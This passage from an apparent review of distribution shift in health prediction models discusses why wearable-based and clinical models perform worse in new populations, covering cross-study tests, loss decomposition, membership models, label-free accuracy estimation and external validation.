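Two years later, Kasl, Soltani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *A cross-study Analysis of Wearable Datasets and the Generalizability of Acute Illness*, comparing four studies that each had thousands of wearable users. They first examined how resting heart rate relates to age. Multiple regression, the standard way to adjust for several characteristics at once, led to conflicting conclusions across the studies. Selection is one possible reason. If the older people who join one study are mostly keen walkers and those who join another are not, age will appear to affect resting heart rate differently in the two studies.

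Kasl and colleagues then trained a common type of model for three daily tasks: detecting a positive test for a respiratory virus, flu symptoms and fever symptoms. On all three, most models did worse on the other cohorts than on their own. Using a method that divides a loss in performance between changes in the predictors and changes in the risk at each predictor value (concept shift), they attribute most of the change to concept shift.

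If they are right, importance weighting would not have helped much, because it corrects only for a different mix of people. But "concept shift" here covers anything that changes the recorded risk at a given reading, including causes unrelated to the body. Suppose that a given rise in overnight heart rate coincides with fever on 4% of nights in two cohorts, but participants in one cohort report only half their fevers. The recorded risk in that cohort is 2%, so the analysis will find a concept shift even though the illness is the same. Two devices that define resting heart rate differently would have a similar effect. The result is strong evidence that illness detectors perform worse when moved between cohorts, but weaker evidence that infections affect the people in them differently.

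### Sleep quality in two similar groups

Studies from 2025 tested models across populations for other outcomes. *The Impact of Domain Shift on Predicting Perceived Sleep Quality from Wearables* (Abdalazim, Alchieri and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets that should be easy to transfer models between. Both come from young adults in the same region who wore an Empatica E4 wristband for about 30 nights and rated their sleep each morning. M2sleep has 16 participants, and BiheartS has ten, nine of them men.

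A classifier could still identify which dataset a night came from with a balanced accuracy of 90.72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers describe this difference between the datasets as covariate shift. They also found that most predictors correlated differently with sleep ratings in the two datasets, which suggests a concept shift as well.

The table shows how often two kinds of model correctly classified a night as good or bad from the sensor data. An ordinary model stays fixed after training, while a personalised model starts out the same way and then updates each time the new user rates a night.

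| Method and test dataset | Ordinary, trained on same dataset | Ordinary, trained on other dataset | Personalised, trained on same dataset | Personalised, trained on other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, M2sleep | 51.3% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Neural network, M2sleep | 55.5% | 57.4% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Linear, BiheartS | 64.4% | 49.6% | 69.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural network, BiheartS | 63.7% | 45.2% | 59.0% | 56.5% |

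The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 18.54 percentage points, is the neural network's drop in accuracy on BiheartS. It is the worst of 12 comparisons, some of which involve models that used participants' own reports, such as bedtime. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, but in five of the 12 comparisons it rose slightly on the other dataset. These rises were mostly on M2sleep, where the sensor models were hardly better than guessing even when trained on M2sleep itself.

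With ten people and about 30 nights each, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, and by more if one person's nights resemble each other. The study's random-guess baseline, which should average 50%, scored 47.4% on M2sleep and 52.8% on BiheartS. An 18-point drop is probably real, but many of the smaller differences could be noise.

### Do personalised models solve the problem?

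Abdalazim and colleagues conclude that personalised models are robust. The M2sleep results support this, with losses of less than 2 points, but on BiheartS the models lost up to 7. The average loss for personalised models over all 12 comparisons was about 2.4 points, a third of the loss for ordinary models.

The comparison would be more convincing with a stronger baseline. If someone rates 70% of nights as good, always predicting "good" is right 70% of the time. The study's personalised baseline instead drew answers at random in proportion to how common they were, which would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A personalised model could therefore beat the baseline by learning each user's usual answer and nothing about sleep. This is plausible because repeating a user's last answer did about as well as a random forest in the seven app datasets that Allgaier and Pryss examined.

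Personalised models also need the user to keep supplying the answer that the model is meant to predict. Users can reasonably rate their sleep every morning, but they cannot confirm a diagnosis of depression that often. Abdalazim and colleagues therefore proposed a method that needs no labels from the new user. It groups similar nights in the training data, fits a separate model to each group, and assigns each new night to the nearest group. The largest gain was 13.45 points, which raised a neural network's accuracy from 44%, worse than guessing, to about 57%. This was still below the 61% that the network achieved when trained and tested on the same dataset.

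### Anxiety across tasks and countries

Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, tested models across different situations as well as different groups of people. They recorded heart signals and skin conductance from 102 Indian students who gave a short speech, joined a group discussion and had an interview. After each task, the students filled in a five-question form, and those who scored at least 15 out of 25 were counted as anxious.

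| Training and test data | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same students, same task | 0.82 (speech), 0.79 (discussion), 0.82 (interview) |
| Same students, different task | 0.57 to 0.65 |
| Indian students, then two foreign datasets | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Two foreign datasets, then Indian students | 0.62 to 0.67 |

The models seem to have performed much worse when the task changed, and no worse again when the country changed. The starting score of about 0.8 is too high, though, because the researchers divided short segments of the recordings between training and test data, so the same students appeared in both. Each student had one label per task, so a model could score well by recognising the student. In a different task, this can lead to wrong predictions, because 53 students were anxious during the speech and 26 during the discussion, which means at least 27 changed labels. Part of the fall from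 0.82 therefore happened because the leakage no longer helped the models.

The scores on other datasets are also too high, for another reason. For each test, Sahu and colleagues tried 155 models, combining five methods with 31 sets of predictors, and reported the one that did best on the test data. One of these datasets has about 270 segments. If 155 independent models with no predictive ability were tested on it, the best would have an AUROC of about 0.59 by chance. The models were not independent, which lowers this figure, but several segments came from each person, which raises it. When the researchers averaged the results for each set of predictors over several tests, the best set had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.62.

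The foreign datasets also define anxiety differently. In WESAD, a laboratory dataset of 15 people, "anxious" means someone was speaking or doing arithmetic before a panel, and "not anxious" means they were reading magazines. A model can separate these states by detecting any exertion. That may be why the highest scores, up to 0.74, were on WESAD, while the best model trained on the Indian speeches scored only 0.62 on the other dataset's speeches.

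Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 comparison of stress datasets, with high scores on WESAD and near-chance scores on two others recorded with the same wristband. Four years after GLOBEM, researchers had extended the tests to more outcomes and countries, but models for mental states still transferred poorly.

### Do larger models transfer better?

Cross-study tests so far offer little support for the idea that larger models learn more general patterns. In the two-university data, the best of 15 established neural networks had an AUROC of 0.523 on a left-out dataset, compared with 0.541 for the best older depression algorithm. Reorder did better, but mainly because of its additional training task, since it has the same architecture as one of the standard networks. On a different task, Sahu and colleagues found that simpler methods had a higher AUROC than a network with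 five hidden layers in all six tests.

These datasets were small, though, and neural networks usually need a lot of data. The two-university study had only seven or eight thousand questionnaire results. Foundation models are the more serious attempt at scale. These are large networks that first learn the structure of sensor signals from unlabelled recordings. Developers then fit a small model on top with the few labelled cases they have.

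Google's hypertension detector works this way, and Apple's has a similar structure. Both companies tested the finished system on newly recruited people, which most academic studies don't do. But the participants were American volunteers who wore the company's own watch, so neither test shows how well the system would work on another brand of watch or in another country.

In the benchmark that Schuetz and colleagues published with OpenMHC, which uses data from ordinary app users, carefully tuned XGBoost stayed competitive with neural networks. XGBoost is a widely used form of gradient boosting that needs far less computing power. All the participants come from the My Heart Counts study, a self-selected group of iPhone owners, so the benchmark does not show whether a method that does well on it would also do well in other populations.

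A large network may also be better at recognising individual people. The foundation model that Racz and Csukly tested on brain recordings gained a great deal from leakage between participants, and a person's pulse and way of moving are distinctive too.

How much larger networks and datasets can help depends on the kind of shift. Unlabelled recordings from millions of people can teach a network what a pulse looks like during movement, on darker skin or at age 80, which should reduce errors from noise or from sparse data on some groups. But if 30% of people with low step counts have depression in one population and 10% in another, developers cannot learn this from unlabelled recordings. They need labels from the new population, or a predictor such as age that explains the difference. If Kasl and colleagues are right that concept shift causes most of the loss, a bigger network trained on more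 of the same signals will recover only a small part of it.

### Evidence against the pessimistic reading

Some models built on wearable data do work outside their own study. In the American Life in Realtime experiment, the model trained on the probability sample performed about as well on volunteers as on people from that sample.

A failed model can also be improved without any new diagnoses. McFarlane and co-authors, several of whom work for the medical device company Philips, took an algorithm that predicted infections in hospital patients and used it to detect COVID-19 from wearable data. The AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. They then adjusted for the circumstances in which the readings were taken and realigned the data, using recordings from a small group of healthy wearers, and the AUROC rose to 0.74. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from differences between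 readings taken in a hospital bed and in daily life, rather than from a difference in how infection affects the body. The model could still rank people usefully once the data were adjusted, which can't be assumed of the depression algorithms.

Substitute labels in one of the four datasets can't be the main reason for those algorithms' low scores, because the algorithms scored no worse on that dataset than on the other three. The dataset came from the first university in 2018, when students had not filled in the usual weekly depression questionnaire. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a rule based on two questions about mood, which agreed with the questionnaire 74.5% of the time in the following year's data. If the errors were random, they would roughly halve any model's advantage over chance, so a true balanced accuracy of 0.59 would look like 0.55. However, a short questionnaire is an imperfect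 measure of depression in all four datasets.

Small numbers of ill people are a more general problem, even in large cohorts. *Utilizing Wearable Device Data for Syndromic Surveillance* describes a fever detector based on data from 63,153 people who wore a smart ring. Keeping only days with a completed questionnaire, a temperature reading and two nights of wear left 724 days with fever, from 463 people, and 342,430 days without. At that rate, a cohort of 5,000 would contain fewer than 40 people with a recorded fever, and an AUROC of 0.75 would be uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. A drop of 0.05 on one outside cohort of that size could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results of Kasl and colleagues, because most models lost performance on all three tasks, and chance would have made about as many models improve as decline.

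## Methods for explaining and predicting a loss of performance

When a model performs worse on new people, its developers want to know why so that they can repair it. Explaining the loss requires outcomes from both the original and the new population. A hospital considering a model wants to know whether it will perform worse on its own patients, usually before their outcomes are known. The prediction must then use only the patients' predictor values, and every method for making it relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from those values.

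### Dividing a loss between the mix of people and everything else

Suppose a model classifies 90% of younger people and 70% of older people correctly. In the study, 80% of participants are younger, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%, or 86%. In a hospital where 30% of patients are younger, the same accuracies give 76%. If the hospital observes 68%, the age mix explains ten of the 18 percentage points lost. The other eight could come from a concept shift, a different device, or a difference within the age groups, such as older patients who are mostly 85 instead of 65.

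The share of the loss attributed to the age mix depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the hospital's accuracy is 89% for younger patients and 59% for older ones, which gives the observed 68%. Applying these accuracies to the study's age mix lowers the total from 86% to 83%, and then changing the mix lowers it by another 15 points. The mix therefore accounts for ten points if it is changed first and 15 if it is changed second, and both calculations are correct. They differ because the hospital has a larger share of older patients and the model is also less accurate for older patients there than in the study. The combined effect of these two changes can be attributed to either the mix or the accuracy.

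*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) makes the comparison on a shared distribution, made up mostly of the kinds of people common in both populations. A group that makes up a share p of the study and q of the hospital gets a weight proportional to pq / (p + q). In the example, the formula gives 0.22 for younger people and 0.16 for older people, so younger people make up 58% of the shared distribution.

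| Age mix | Accuracy in each age group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Study (80% younger) | Study | 86.0% |
| Shared (58% younger) | Study | 81.7% |
| Shared (58% younger) | Hospital | 76.5% |
| Hospital (30% younger) | Hospital | 68.0% |

The mix now accounts for 4.3 + 8.5 = 12.8 points and the change within age groups for 5.2. This split is still a convention, since it depends on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues list other reasonable choices, but found that the choice made little difference to their conclusions.

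With dozens of predictors, there are too many kinds of people to list. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that a person came from the hospital dataset rather than the study. If the two datasets are equally large, this probability is 78% for an older person in the example and 27% for a younger person. Weighting each study participant by this probability produces the shared mix. Someone who could only have come from the study gets almost no weight, because the hospital dataset has nobody similar to compare them with.

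The appropriate repair depends on which of the three steps in the table has a large loss. A large loss in the top step means the hospital has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly in the study, so reweighting the study data may be enough. A large loss in the bottom step means the hospital has people whom the study rarely included, and developers need data on them. If the loss is large in the middle step, developers need new outcomes from the hospital or a predictor that the model lacks.

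Cai and colleagues tested the decomposition on American census data, using models that predict who has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 61% accurate in Maryland, where people are more educated. They had deliberately left education out of the predictors. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between predictors and outcome, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. The decomposition indicated that people were missing from the training data, and adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

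The researchers created these shifts, so they knew the right answer. That makes the tests convincing, but they were also easier than real cases, because the missing predictor was in the same census file, while people's reasons for joining a health study usually aren't recorded.

The decomposition works for measures that average over people, such as accuracy, but does not directly apply to the AUROC, which compares pairs of people. It also cannot identify what causes the middle step, so the concept shift that Kasl and colleagues found may not come from the illness itself.

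### Membership models

Validation on a second sample is a hard test of a model only if that sample differs from the original one. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) measure this difference with a membership model, a logistic regression that uses the outcome and all the clinical model's predictors to predict whether a person belongs to the development or validation sample. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the samples are almost interchangeable and the validation tested reproducibility, while a higher value means that it tested transportability.

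Their example is an eight-predictor model for deep vein thrombosis, developed on primary care patients and tested on three other samples. The last column of the table converts the reported average error in calibration into the actual risk of patients whose predicted risk is 30%.

| Sample | Patients | With a clot | Membership AUROC | Model's AUROC | Actual risk at a predicted 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
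| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | | 0.79 | 30% |
| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | about 20% |
| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | about 29% |
| Validation 3, hospital care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | about 45% |

The model predicted risks that were clearly too high for the sample most like the original one and nearly right for the sample least like it. Discrimination improved in both of the clearly different samples because their patients had a wider spread of predicted risks. So the membership AUROC does not forecast performance, but it helps readers decide how much a good result should count. Here, the good discrimination in the second and third samples is better evidence of transportability than the result in the first.

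De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, using data from 14 studies on 11,931 patients with a brain haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm. They left out one study at a time, fitted the model on the other 13 and tested it on the one left out. The table shows six of the 14 tests. Its last column gives the AUROC the model would have had in that study's patients if its predicted risks had been right.

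| Study left out | Patients | Membership AUROC | Model's AUROC | AUROC if the risks were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH | 1,484 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| IMASH | 327 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| HHU | 60 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

SHOP and IMASH were about equally different from the other studies, but the model did very well in one and no better than chance in the other. Across all 14 studies, the correlation between the membership AUROC and the model's AUROC was about 0.04. A researcher who validated the model on only one study could have found that it performed very well or no better than chance, depending on the study.

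The last column helps explain the failures. The model's AUROC in internal validation was 0.77. ISAT had excluded about 90% of the patients it screened, which left a group with similar, mostly good prospects. Even correct risks would have given an AUROC of only 0.70 in that group, so the mix of patients explains most of the drop to 0.68. In IMASH, correct risks would have given 0.78 with the mix taken into account. The mix therefore explains none of the drop, although De Winkel and colleagues attribute the result to it, and the predictor effects must have been wrong for those patients. IMASH had not recorded two of the six predictors, which the researchers filled in statistically. That may have contributed to the drop, though the model reached 0.73 in another study that lacked the same two.

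A membership model can also miss a reversal in the relationship between a predictor and the outcome, even though a reversal can make a clinical model wrong for most people. Suppose that two samples each have 100 people, of whom 50 are ill and 50 have a raised reading. In the study, 40 of the ill people have the raised reading, but in the other sample only 10 do. A clinical model that learned from the study to predict illness from the reading would be wrong for most people in the other sample. Because both samples have the same number of ill people and the same number of raised readings, a logistic regression with separate terms for the reading and the outcome has a membership AUROC of 0.5. It detects the reversal only if the researchers add an interaction between the two terms.

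Membership models require data on individuals from both samples, which companies and hospitals often cannot share. Debray and colleagues suggest that developers publish at least the average and spread of their model's scores, and show that an approximate membership model can be built from the averages of the predictors and the correlations between them. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, developed a related method that separates the effect of sample characteristics on discrimination from the effect of predictor weights that do not generalise.

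### Comparing predictors before outcomes are known

Without outcomes, the simplest check is to test whether each predictor differs between the study and the new population. With large datasets, almost every test gives a statistically significant result. If resting heart rate has a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, a difference of 0.2 beats between two groups of 50,000 people has a p-value of about 0.002. In the invented depression formula, that difference would change the score by 0.006, a negligible amount. Testing each predictor separately also misses changes in combinations of predictors.

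A dataset classifier can detect differences in combinations of variables. Researchers pool the unlabelled data from both populations, train a classifier to predict which population each person came from, and test it on held-out people. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the classifier found no difference. In the example with younger and older people, a classifier that uses only age has an AUROC of 0.75.

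This measures the size of a shift, which is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose a watch flags everyone with a raised reading as infected. In the study, 10% of people with normal readings and 90% of those with raised readings are infected. The table compares the study with two deployment populations, each of 1,000 people.

| | Study | Hospital ward | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, normal reading | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 360 of 900 |
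| Infected, raised reading | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| AUROC of a dataset classifier | | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of the watch | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| AUROC of the watch | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

In the ward, most people have raised readings, so the classifier easily distinguishes them from the study population. But the watch works as well as before, and its predicted risks are still correct. The new variant infects 270 more people without raising their readings. The readings are the same as in the study, so no test on them can detect the change, but the watch now misses 360 infections instead of 90.

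Real shifts are rarely so extreme in either direction. A dataset classifier is still useful for finding faults, because the predictors it relies on most are the ones that differ most between the datasets. If it tells the datasets apart almost perfectly from step counts alone, researchers should check whether the devices count steps in the same way.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A phone app can also check each input separately and refuse to give a result when the input is unlike anything in the study data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues tested this in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) on neural networks that classify skin lesions from photographs, lung sounds from recordings and Parkinson's disease from phone motion data. One of their detectors measures how far an input's internal representation in the network lies from the average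 for each class, relative to the usual spread. They set its threshold to accept 95% of inputs that resemble the study data.

Without a detector for inputs unrelated to its task, the skin model classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Two of the three detectors rejected at least 95% of the faces. The third, which uses the network's output scores, rejected none.

Inputs that resembled the study data were harder for the detectors to reject. The skin model's accuracy fell from 92% on its own data to 74% on another collection of skin images, but the detectors rejected only 10% to 26% of those images. The lung model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from another stethoscope, and the best detector rejected 46% of them. An accuracy of 2.1% is far below chance, so the labels probably also differed between the two collections. That would be a difference in outcomes,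 which a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect.

Park and colleagues then studied how people react to a warning. They showed 192 people online simulated results from the three models, with and without a score from 0 to 100 for how familiar the input was to the model. High scores increased participants' trust in the results, and low scores reduced it. The scores also affected how willing participants were to make a medical decision, but less strongly. The scenarios were hypothetical and used other people's data, so the answers had no real consequences.

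The scale of the score is a more serious problem than the hypothetical setting. Any input that passed the threshold got at least 90 out of 100, so between 74% and 90% of the images from the other skin collection would have scored that high, although the model was wrong on a quarter of the whole collection. Users would have trusted many wrong results because the images looked familiar.

Rejection also disadvantages people whom the study left out. If a skin model has learned only from pale skin, a detector may reject photographs of darker skin. Park and colleagues point out that these rejections would alert developers to the gap in their data, but in the meantime the people who send those photographs get no result.

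### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers output a probability with each answer. A predicted illness risk of either 90% or 10% means 90% confidence in the classification. If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a hospital could estimate accuracy by running the model on its own patients and averaging the confidence. However, neural networks calibrated on one population are seldom calibrated on another.

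Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, developed a method that does not take the probabilities literally:

1. Run the model on held-out study data with known outcomes. Suppose it classifies 860 of 1,000 people correctly.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 860 of the 1,000 exceed, say 62%.
3. Run the model on the new population and count how many people exceed 62%. If 760 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 76%.

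On standard image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the example with younger and older patients, it could plausibly detect the ten points lost to the age mix, since the model would tend to be less confident about older people. It would detect the other eight only if the change that caused them also lowered the model's confidence. The watch in the previous table reports 90% confidence for everyone, so average confidence would give an accuracy estimate of 90% in all three populations, including the one where accuracy is 63%.

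*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) makes the related criticism that estimates based only on a model's own outputs become less reliable under shift because the shift amplifies the model's biases. It proposes combining the model's outputs with those of a large, independently trained model and measuring how closely the original model agrees with the combination. This should help when the two models make different mistakes. It would not help with the new variant, because the second model would receive the same normal readings.

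### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in a new population without an assumption that fixes the risk at each predictor value there. This holds even when the study's joint distribution and the predictor values in the new population are known perfectly. Any method that is right under one assumption will be wrong under another.

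They illustrate this with two bell curves, and the watch example shows it too. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in a new town have raised readings, compared with 100 in the study. Two explanations fit the readings equally well.

| | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, normal reading | 70 of 700 | 295 of 700 |
| Infected, raised reading | 270 of 300 | 295 of 300 |
| Total infected | 340 | 590 |
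| Accuracy of the watch | 90% | 70% |

Under covariate shift, the risk of infection is still 10% for people without raised readings and 90% for people with them. Under prevalence shift, half of infected people and about 1% of the others have raised readings, as in the study, so it would take 590 infections to produce 300 raised readings. Collecting more readings would not show which shift had occurred.

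Knowledge about the disease can make one column more plausible. Because infection causes the raised reading, a prevalence shift is the better first guess. If people in the town have raised readings for some other reason, both columns may be wrong. Finding out whether a few people are infected helps far more than collecting more readings. Among 20 people with normal readings, researchers would expect to find about two infections if one column is right and about eight if the other is.

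Most methods for estimating performance without labels assume covariate shift, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. The standard technique applies importance weighting to the labelled study participants and measures accuracy on the weighted sample. The paper adds that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from, but in practice the population and data quality can change together.

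Another problem with health data is that outcomes are often known only for people whom someone decided to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for both problems at once in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. Suppose that the study in the age example has 1,000 participants, but outcomes are known for only 400 of the 800 younger people and 50 of the 200 older ones. The model is right for 360 of those 400 younger people and 35 of those 50 older ones.

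- Accuracy among people with known outcomes is 395 of 450, or 88%.
- Each younger person gets a weight of (0.3 / 0.8) × (1 / 0.5) = 0.75, and each older person (0.7 / 0.2) × (1 / 0.25) = 14.
- The weighted number of correct classifications is 0.75 × 360 + 14 × 35 = 760 in 1,000, or 76%.

This is the accuracy the hospital would have if only the age mix had changed. But 50 older people now carry 70% of the weight, so the estimate is uncertain by about nine points in either direction. Ulichney and Coston's full estimator also predicts the model's error from the predictors and uses that prediction to correct mistakes in the weights. On eICU, a database of intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

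They state that two of their assumptions cannot be tested directly on the available data. The first is that risks are the same in both populations. The second is that, among people with the same predictor values, those with known outcomes are just as likely to be ill as those with unknown outcomes. Mobile health studies often violate the second assumption because a watch does not record the symptoms that lead people to get tested.

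Ranking several models may be easier than estimating how well any of them works. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared six large chest X-ray models across three changes of hospital. For each range of a model's outputs, its method tries both possible labels on the new images and measures how much the choice affects a further classifier. In the best of several results, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, which for six models means that only one pair of neighbours was swapped. Even a correct ranking would not show whether the top model was good enough for a hospital to use.

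Both of these 2026 tests used hospital data. Wearable data are likely to be harder, because self-reported outcomes and differences between devices make it less plausible that the recorded risk at each reading stays the same.

### Simulating a population before deployment

Researchers can also try to simulate the new population before collecting any data from it. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. It simulates users to compare versions of the algorithm that decides when to send a suggestion, but anyone deploying a model based on step counts also needs to know how the new users will walk.

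Two HeartSteps trials had enrolled heart patients in Seattle. A later trial enrolled overweight, sedentary adults in Southern California between June 2020 and October 2022. The Seattle patients walked most around midday, while the Californians had one peak in the morning and another in the late afternoon. Xu and colleagues replayed history, treating the Californian trial as if it had not happened yet. They built the simulator in three steps:

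1. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, to generate hourly step counts from the Fitbit records of 1,507 All of Us participants.
2. They adjusted a small part of the model to data from 113 Seattle patients, so that it also learned how people respond to suggestions.
3. They asked a language model to forecast the Californians' daily pattern from the location and entry criteria of the trials, and shifted the simulator towards that forecast.

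The table compares the simulated data with the real Californian data. A smaller distance means the simulated days are more realistic. The last column shows how much simulated people vary in how closely their steps in one hour follow those in previous hours, as a share of the variation among real people.

| Source of data | Distance from real days | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator after all three steps | 8.34 | 0.28 |
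| Simulator without the forecast | 8.43 | 0.30 |
| Best simple method (nearest neighbours) | 8.62 | 0.04 |
| Real data from Seattle | 9.24 | 0.95 |
| Real data from California | 8.30 | 1.06 |

The simulated days were almost as close to the real data as a fresh sample of real days would be, and closer than the Seattle data. Most of that closeness came from the first two steps. The forecast reduced the distance by only 0.09, which is within the margin of error. It made the lengths of activity stretches more realistic, but made the relationship between neighbouring hours slightly less realistic. The language model correctly predicted less activity than in Seattle and more of it late in the day, but it missed the morning peak. It was also presumably trained on text written after the pandemic, so even this forecast may partly reflect hindsight.

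The replay was also not fully blind, because the simulator generated each virtual participant from a real Californian participant's baseline survey and the suggestions that person had received. A team would have the surveys only after recruiting people, so before recruitment it would also have to guess who would join.

The simulated people are also much too alike, with less than a third of the real differences on this measure. This is far better than the simpler methods, but a clinical prediction model has to rank people, and a ranking is hard to test on people who differ so little. The simulator also learns when people wear the device, not only how they walk. Hours without steps made up 42% of the Seattle data and 12% of the Californian data, and Xu and colleagues attribute the low Californian share to people wearing the tracker while they were active.

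Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the method on only one shift within one programme, and that its use elsewhere is a hypothesis. When they replayed the earlier step, from All of Us to Seattle, one of the simpler methods reproduced whole days better than their simulator (9.65 against 10.22). They conclude that simple resampling is often enough when the next population resembles the previous one.

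Even a perfect simulator of this kind would supply only step counts. To predict how well a depression model would work in California, researchers would also have to assume what share of people at each step count are depressed there, because step counts, whether simulated or real, don't contain that information.

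## How much validation is enough before and after deployment

Unlabelled data cannot show whether a model works for a new group of people, so someone has to find out who in that group is ill. Researchers disagree about who should do this, on how many people and how often. The usual standard has been one external validation, which many now consider too little and some want to replace.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

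If a hospital reads that a model did well in another city, it has to accept six further claims to conclude that the model will also do well with its own patients.

- **The published test measured performance accurately.** Many tests are too small for this. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a COVID-19 model whose predicted risks were exactly right, with 100 patients in each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from 0% to about 30%.
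- **The published measure is the one that matters.** Researchers sometimes call a model validated because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. EuroSCORE, the cardiac surgery model, kept an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. By the end it predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, and 2.8% did.
- **The patients are alike.** In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 hospitals, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Patients' ages and tumour sizes differed even among Italian cancer centres.
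- **The measurements mean the same thing.** A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, it fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's success came from hospital routines, which differ elsewhere.
- **Nothing important has changed since the test.** Models of kidney injury built on American veterans admitted in 2003 overestimated risk more and more up to 2012, while their AUROC stayed near 0.75.
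- **Using the model will not change the outcomes.** If doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the event, the prediction turns out wrong because it was useful.

All the examples except the simulation come from *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). If a hospital is 90% sure of each of the six claims, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only 53% sure that all six are true (0.9⁶). A model can still work if one claim is slightly wrong, so 53% is not the probability that it will work.

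### Why a second hospital may not reveal the problem

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, separate avoidable mistakes from differences in how hospitals produce data. The mistakes are overfitting, leaked information, mismatched definitions and using a model to answer the wrong question.

A 1997 model predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, but its developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors tended to admit them straight to intensive care. At home they would have been in much greater danger. A test in a second hospital would probably have confirmed the model if doctors there also sent asthma patients to intensive care. External validation can show that a prediction holds under similar care, but not that it answers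 the doctor's question.

Other differences come from local routines. Staff decide which tests to order and when, and a flexible model can learn that a blood test on a Sunday means somebody was worried. Lasko and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know why a colleague ordered a scan. Removing such information can make predictions worse, as in the study of weekday and weekend admissions to intensive care. Similarly, charging a watch at night or ignoring a questionnaire may be a sign of illness in one study but mean little in an app that sends fewer reminders.

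Adding data from the new hospital to the training set usually restores performance there, but at a third hospital the model can again perform close to chance. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the drop comes from avoidable mistakes and how much from real differences between sites.

### External validation, local validation or both

The best argument for external validation is that it is an inexpensive way to eliminate bad models. A hospital cannot run its own trial of every published model, and many of the models would fail. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models on patients from clinical trials, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of the drop occurred because trial patients are unusually alike. The rest is a reason for caution at any hospital considering one of these models.

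Repeated external validation also shows how much performance varies. Researchers tested the Wang model, which predicts death from COVID-19, in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The table gives the average result and the range expected to contain the result in 95% of new places. The observed/expected ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number the model predicted.

| Measure | Ideal | Average | Expected range in a new place |
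|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A single test could have given any of these values. Often even one test is missing, and reviewers disagree about what counts. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models for an infection in dialysis patients and found that 14% had an external validation under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one.

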